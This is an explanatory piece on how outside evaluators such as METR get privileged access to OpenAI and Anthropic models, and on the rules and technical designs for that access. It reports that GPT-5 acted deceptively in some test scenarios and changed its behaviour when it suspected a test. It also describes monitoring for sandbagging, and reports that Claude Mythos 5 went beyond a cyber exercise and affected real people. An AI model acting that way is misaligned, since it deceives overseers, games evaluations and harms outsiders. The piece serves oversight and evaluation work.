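Providers let a few outsiders see data that they hide from customers. OpenAI has given selected evaluators access to raw reasoning traces, and in October 2026 Anthropic began giving staff from METR, a non-profit evaluator, access close to what Anthropic's own employees have.

### What METR saw of OpenAI's models

METR spent three weeks in 2025 evaluating the reasoning version of GPT-5. It tentatively concluded that the model was unlikely to be able to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, mislead them about its abilities, or keep itself running outside human control. OpenAI reports that it shared all the key background information METR requested and gave METR access to reasoning traces in some of the tests.

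A monitor built on o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, checked 789 runs and detected no clear evidence of sandbagging. METR staff also read traces themselves and saw that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach to suit the kind of test. It correctly identified the METR task it was working on in one trace but guessed wrong in others.

Apollo Research had rate-limited access to GPT-5's reasoning. In scenarios designed to provoke deception, the model acted deceptively in about 4% of runs, and its traces showed deceptive reasoning beforehand. Signs that it suspected a test were less common in those runs. This suggests that GPT-5 behaves somewhat better when it thinks it is being tested, though the evidence is only a correlation.

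METR could rely on the traces only if OpenAI hadn't trained the model to keep incriminating thoughts out of them. OpenAI said it had applied no direct training pressure of that kind. It gave the same assurance about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that METR evaluated in November 2025. In its report on that model, METR says it did not independently verify OpenAI's assurances.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's GPT-5 report before publication. Sato, commenting on behalf of METR, said the published version left out details of OpenAI's assurances, some longer extracts from traces, and some context about an interim report, but that these omissions did not affect the conclusions. The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report describes similar terms. METR understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion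 about risk that depended on non-public material. METR says it changed no conclusions at OpenAI's request.

METR's access to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was also brief. METR examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, while its main results came from 385 other runs. It found no sandbagging in the 81 transcripts. Even if they had been a random sample and METR had missed nothing, the true rate could have been as high as 3.6%. Eight days into the evaluation, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the model and said METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report two days later.

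In June 2026 OpenAI gave METR the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol through an API. METR (2026) tried to estimate how long a software task can be, measured by the time a person would need, before the model fails half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Because cheating can affect the estimate this much, evaluators need the best available evidence of it, which often includes the reasoning trace.

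Apollo, however, had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's traces. METR's lists of what OpenAI provided for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol do not mention log-probabilities. These agreements therefore let one evaluator read the reasoning but did not help with likelihood scoring or contamination tests.

### What Anthropic has shared

Anthropic's agreements with METR first covered documents. For its review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version. METR also used non-public material in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

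A third review appeared on October 20. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples withheld from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not redact anything.

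The next assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), went much deeper, but readers saw less of the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one difference between the public and private evidence. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private report said that a factor above two was plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

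Anthropic announced employee-like access for METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and said it was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, quotes Anthropic as saying it cannot veto METR's publications under this arrangement. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

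The terms have varied widely:

| Work by METR | What the developer provided | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 2025 | Background information and some traces | Approval of the report |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Raw reasoning through an API, answers to a questionnaire | Approval of the report |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | The internal risk report | Veto and redaction, neither used |
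| Anthropic's research speed, November 2026 | Internal report and extensive other data | Redaction of any non-public information |
| Employee-like access at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Internal tools and contact with staff | Redaction in set categories, no veto |

Government institutes can also get access that customers can't. The UK's AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise with its cyber-misuse safeguards switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. But special access doesn't guarantee complete records, as the missing summaries in AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra showed.

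### Selection and checking

The main benefit of these agreements is that an outsider can use a company's own evidence to contradict the company. METR has done this repeatedly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

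The main weakness of access agreements is that the company chooses who gets access. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but it uses access and free tokens that developers supply. An evaluator that expects to need the same access for the next model has a reason to avoid conflict with the company, even if no one there mentions it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* depended slightly less on any one company, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part and none could end the exercise by withdrawing.

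Other researchers also can't repeat the work. If METR misread a trace, nobody outside the agreement can point to the passage. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a related comment from Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Publishing the monitor's prompt, its error rate on known examples and the number of traces it processed would let others partly check the work without revealing any traces. METR did some of this for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max when it reported that its monitor detected 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging.

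### What the rules require

A legal right of access would limit the company's choice of evaluator. The closest existing commitment is in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

The Code's safety chapter covers models that could pose systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. Under its measure on monitoring after release, signatories promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and the version with the fewest safety restrictions, along with the chains of thought of both. Companies can provide this access through an API, on their own premises or on hardware they supply. They also promise not to retaliate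 against evaluators who test and publish within the Code's conditions.

This commitment lists reasoning traces but not log-probabilities. The company also sets the criteria for choosing evaluators and can claim an exemption for a model that is about as safe as one already assessed. A researcher studying dangerous capabilities could use the commitment to ask for traces, but a psycholinguist who needs surprisal values, or a university group checking whether a mathematics test leaked, has no obvious claim under it.

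The AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. That wording is broad enough to cover log-probabilities, but the power doesn't help researchers whom the Commission has not appointed.

American commitments emphasize audits more. Anthropic says companies signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The law firm Morrison Foerster explained in July 2026 that Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Auditors can check whether a company followed its own procedures by using only documents and interviews, so the Illinois requirement will restore the measurements discussed here only if auditors also receive traces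 or token probabilities.

Academics argued for wider access before most of these arrangements existed. Bucknall and Trager, in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), reviewed published safety research and interviewed researchers about the access they needed. They found that insufficient access often limited the work, but that needs varied greatly by field. They therefore proposed research APIs that would give each project the minimum access it requires. By this standard, a calibration study might get token probabilities without reasoning traces, and a deception study might get traces without probabilities.

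*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can only send inputs and read outputs will miss problems they could find by examining a model's weights and internal activations, or by training it further. It says auditors also need documents about how the developer built and tested the model. To protect the weights, the paper suggests letting auditors run any analysis on a model without being able to download it.

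The strongest objection is that each additional person with access could leak the data, and for reasoning traces, providers particularly fear distillation. This objection is weaker when access is narrow, so the technical design matters.

### Technical compromises

Four designs would each release part of the withheld data:

| Design | What it would restore | Risk that remains for the provider |
|---|---|---|
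| The provider runs the evaluator's scoring code and returns only totals | Likelihood scoring, tests for contaminated datasets, calibration without reasoning | Repeated requests could expose individual values |
| The evaluator works in a secure environment | All five kinds of measurement | A person could leak what they saw |
| The provider releases traces after a delay | Reading of reasoning, checks on summaries and past token counts | Rivals could still train on old traces |
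| The API returns rounded or rate-limited log-probabilities | Letter scoring and calibration; contamination tests if it covers prompts | Many accounts could pool their allowances |

Running the evaluator's code on the provider's machines suits tests that produce a single number. A score on 1,000 questions can take only 1,001 values, so it reveals at most about ten bits of information. For the contamination test based on question order, the provider would return only one p-value. The earlier example of 50 blocks and 50 shuffles per block would need 2,550 texts of about 2,000 tokens each, or 5.1 million tokens, which would cost about $20 at Claude Opus 5.5's input price.

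Totals can still leak individual values if an evaluator is allowed to submit many overlapping sets. If the average log-probability is −1.5000 for 1,000 items and −1.4985 after the evaluator removes one, the removed item's value must be about −3.0. A provider could prevent this by fixing the test set in advance, limiting the number of runs or adding a little noise.

The evaluator takes a risk too, because the provider receives the test questions and could train on them or run the code on a different model. Secure hardware could hide the questions from the provider and the weights from the evaluator, while certifying which model ran. Cai and colleagues measured a small slowdown, which suggests that speed is not the main obstacle.

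Returning totals would help less with measuring the calibration of a model that reasons before it answers, because estimating how often it reaches a given answer would still take many attempts.

A secure environment restores more of the measurements because the evaluator can look at individual cases. It could also provide the trusted reference that customers of closed models lack, since an evaluator could compare sample replies from a certified copy of the model with replies from the public API. The evaluator could still leak what they remember. A person can't memorize the thousands of traces that a distiller would want, but a single trace could contain a valuable research idea or a way around a safeguard.

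Delayed release would let everyone check the traces, but too late to influence a decision about launching the model. Researchers could immediately use the released traces to measure how often summaries omit something important. With 1,000 traces that mention a planted hint, they could estimate, to within about three percentage points, how often the summaries keep the mention. They could then correct earlier findings based on summaries of the same model's reasoning, provided the company had not changed the summarizer. The company could publish a hash of the traces when the model wrote them, to show later that it hadn't edited them.

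Traces still have value to a copier after a delay. R1's were still useful for training small models more than a year after the model's release. But R1's traces are free, so equally useful traces from an old commercial model would add less to what a copier already has. The provider could also limit the release to traces from evaluators' own tests, which contain no customers' data.

Rounding is the simplest compromise and works well for some measurements. If an API rounds log-probabilities to one decimal place, a reported −0.5 means a probability between about 58% and 64%, which is precise enough for most calibration studies. Rounding errors also tend to cancel out over a long text, so perplexity would hardly change. Change detection would be affected more, since it depends on shifts that may be smaller than the rounding step.

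Rounding also erases differences between very confident answers. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 both have log-probabilities that round to zero. Gulati and Wunder found that such small differences help identify errors in a model's yes-or-no verdicts. An API that also returned the log-probability of the alternative answer would preserve most of this information. If the model answered "yes", the log-probability of "no" would be −4.6 in the first case and −6.9 in the second.

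Prompt log-probabilities also need a request limit, because customers choose which token to score and could use that choice to fill in the table of logits that reveals a model's width. For a width of 4,096, a straightforward attack needs a table slightly larger than 4,096 by 4,096. At one request per entry, that is about 17 million requests, which would take more than four years at 10,000 a day. Under the same daily limit, a researcher could score 1,000 four-option questions by full-text likelihood, which takes 4,000 requests, and run the ordering test on the same day. The provider would have to tie the limit to a verified person or institution, so that nobody could get around it by opening more accounts.

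### Open-weight models as stand-ins

A researcher who can't get any of this access can run the experiment on an open-weight model. They can then make every measurement, including ones that no commercial API has ever allowed. They can score any text, read the full trace, blank out part of it and recalculate the answer's probability, or plant test questions in the training data and see whether a detector finds them. Anyone can repeat the work on the same weights years later.

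Such experiments are most useful for testing methods. If a contamination detector fails on an open model whose training data is public, there is little reason to trust it on a closed one. Success on an open model is weaker evidence that the detector will work on a closed one. Lau and colleagues' text-only detector, for example, worked on open base models but not on commercial ones.

Some findings about open models can't be applied to closed ones because they concern a particular product. Qwen's training data can't show whether GPT-6 Astra trained on a given test, and a correct token count from a self-hosted model can't confirm a bill from Anthropic. For these questions, researchers can use an open model to test how reliable a method is, but they still need data from the closed model to apply it.

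Findings about the behaviour of open models, such as how often a model mentions a hint or how well its confidence matches its accuracy, might carry over to closed ones. This is uncertain because closed flagships may be larger and their developers use unpublished training methods. Post-training alone can greatly change calibration, as OpenAI's figures for GPT-4 showed, so an open model with similar benchmark scores to a closed one could have very different confidence figures.

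Even models from the same developer can differ too much for one to stand in for another. GPT-6 Astra, for example, can control what it writes in its reasoning much better than GPT-5.5. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss is older than both, so a researcher who relied on its traces would probably overestimate how easily a monitor could read Astra's.

Researchers can partly test whether an open model is a suitable stand-in for a closed one by comparing everything that both reveal: written answers, stated confidence, agreement over repeated attempts and reactions to a planted hint. A large mismatch is a good reason to reject the stand-in. A close match makes the stand-in more plausible, but two models can give the same answers with different underlying probabilities, or react to a hint equally often while only one mentions it in its reasoning. An evaluator with private access could measure how often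 such hidden differences occur by running the same experiment on both models, then publish the results of the comparison without releasing any of the closed model's traces.
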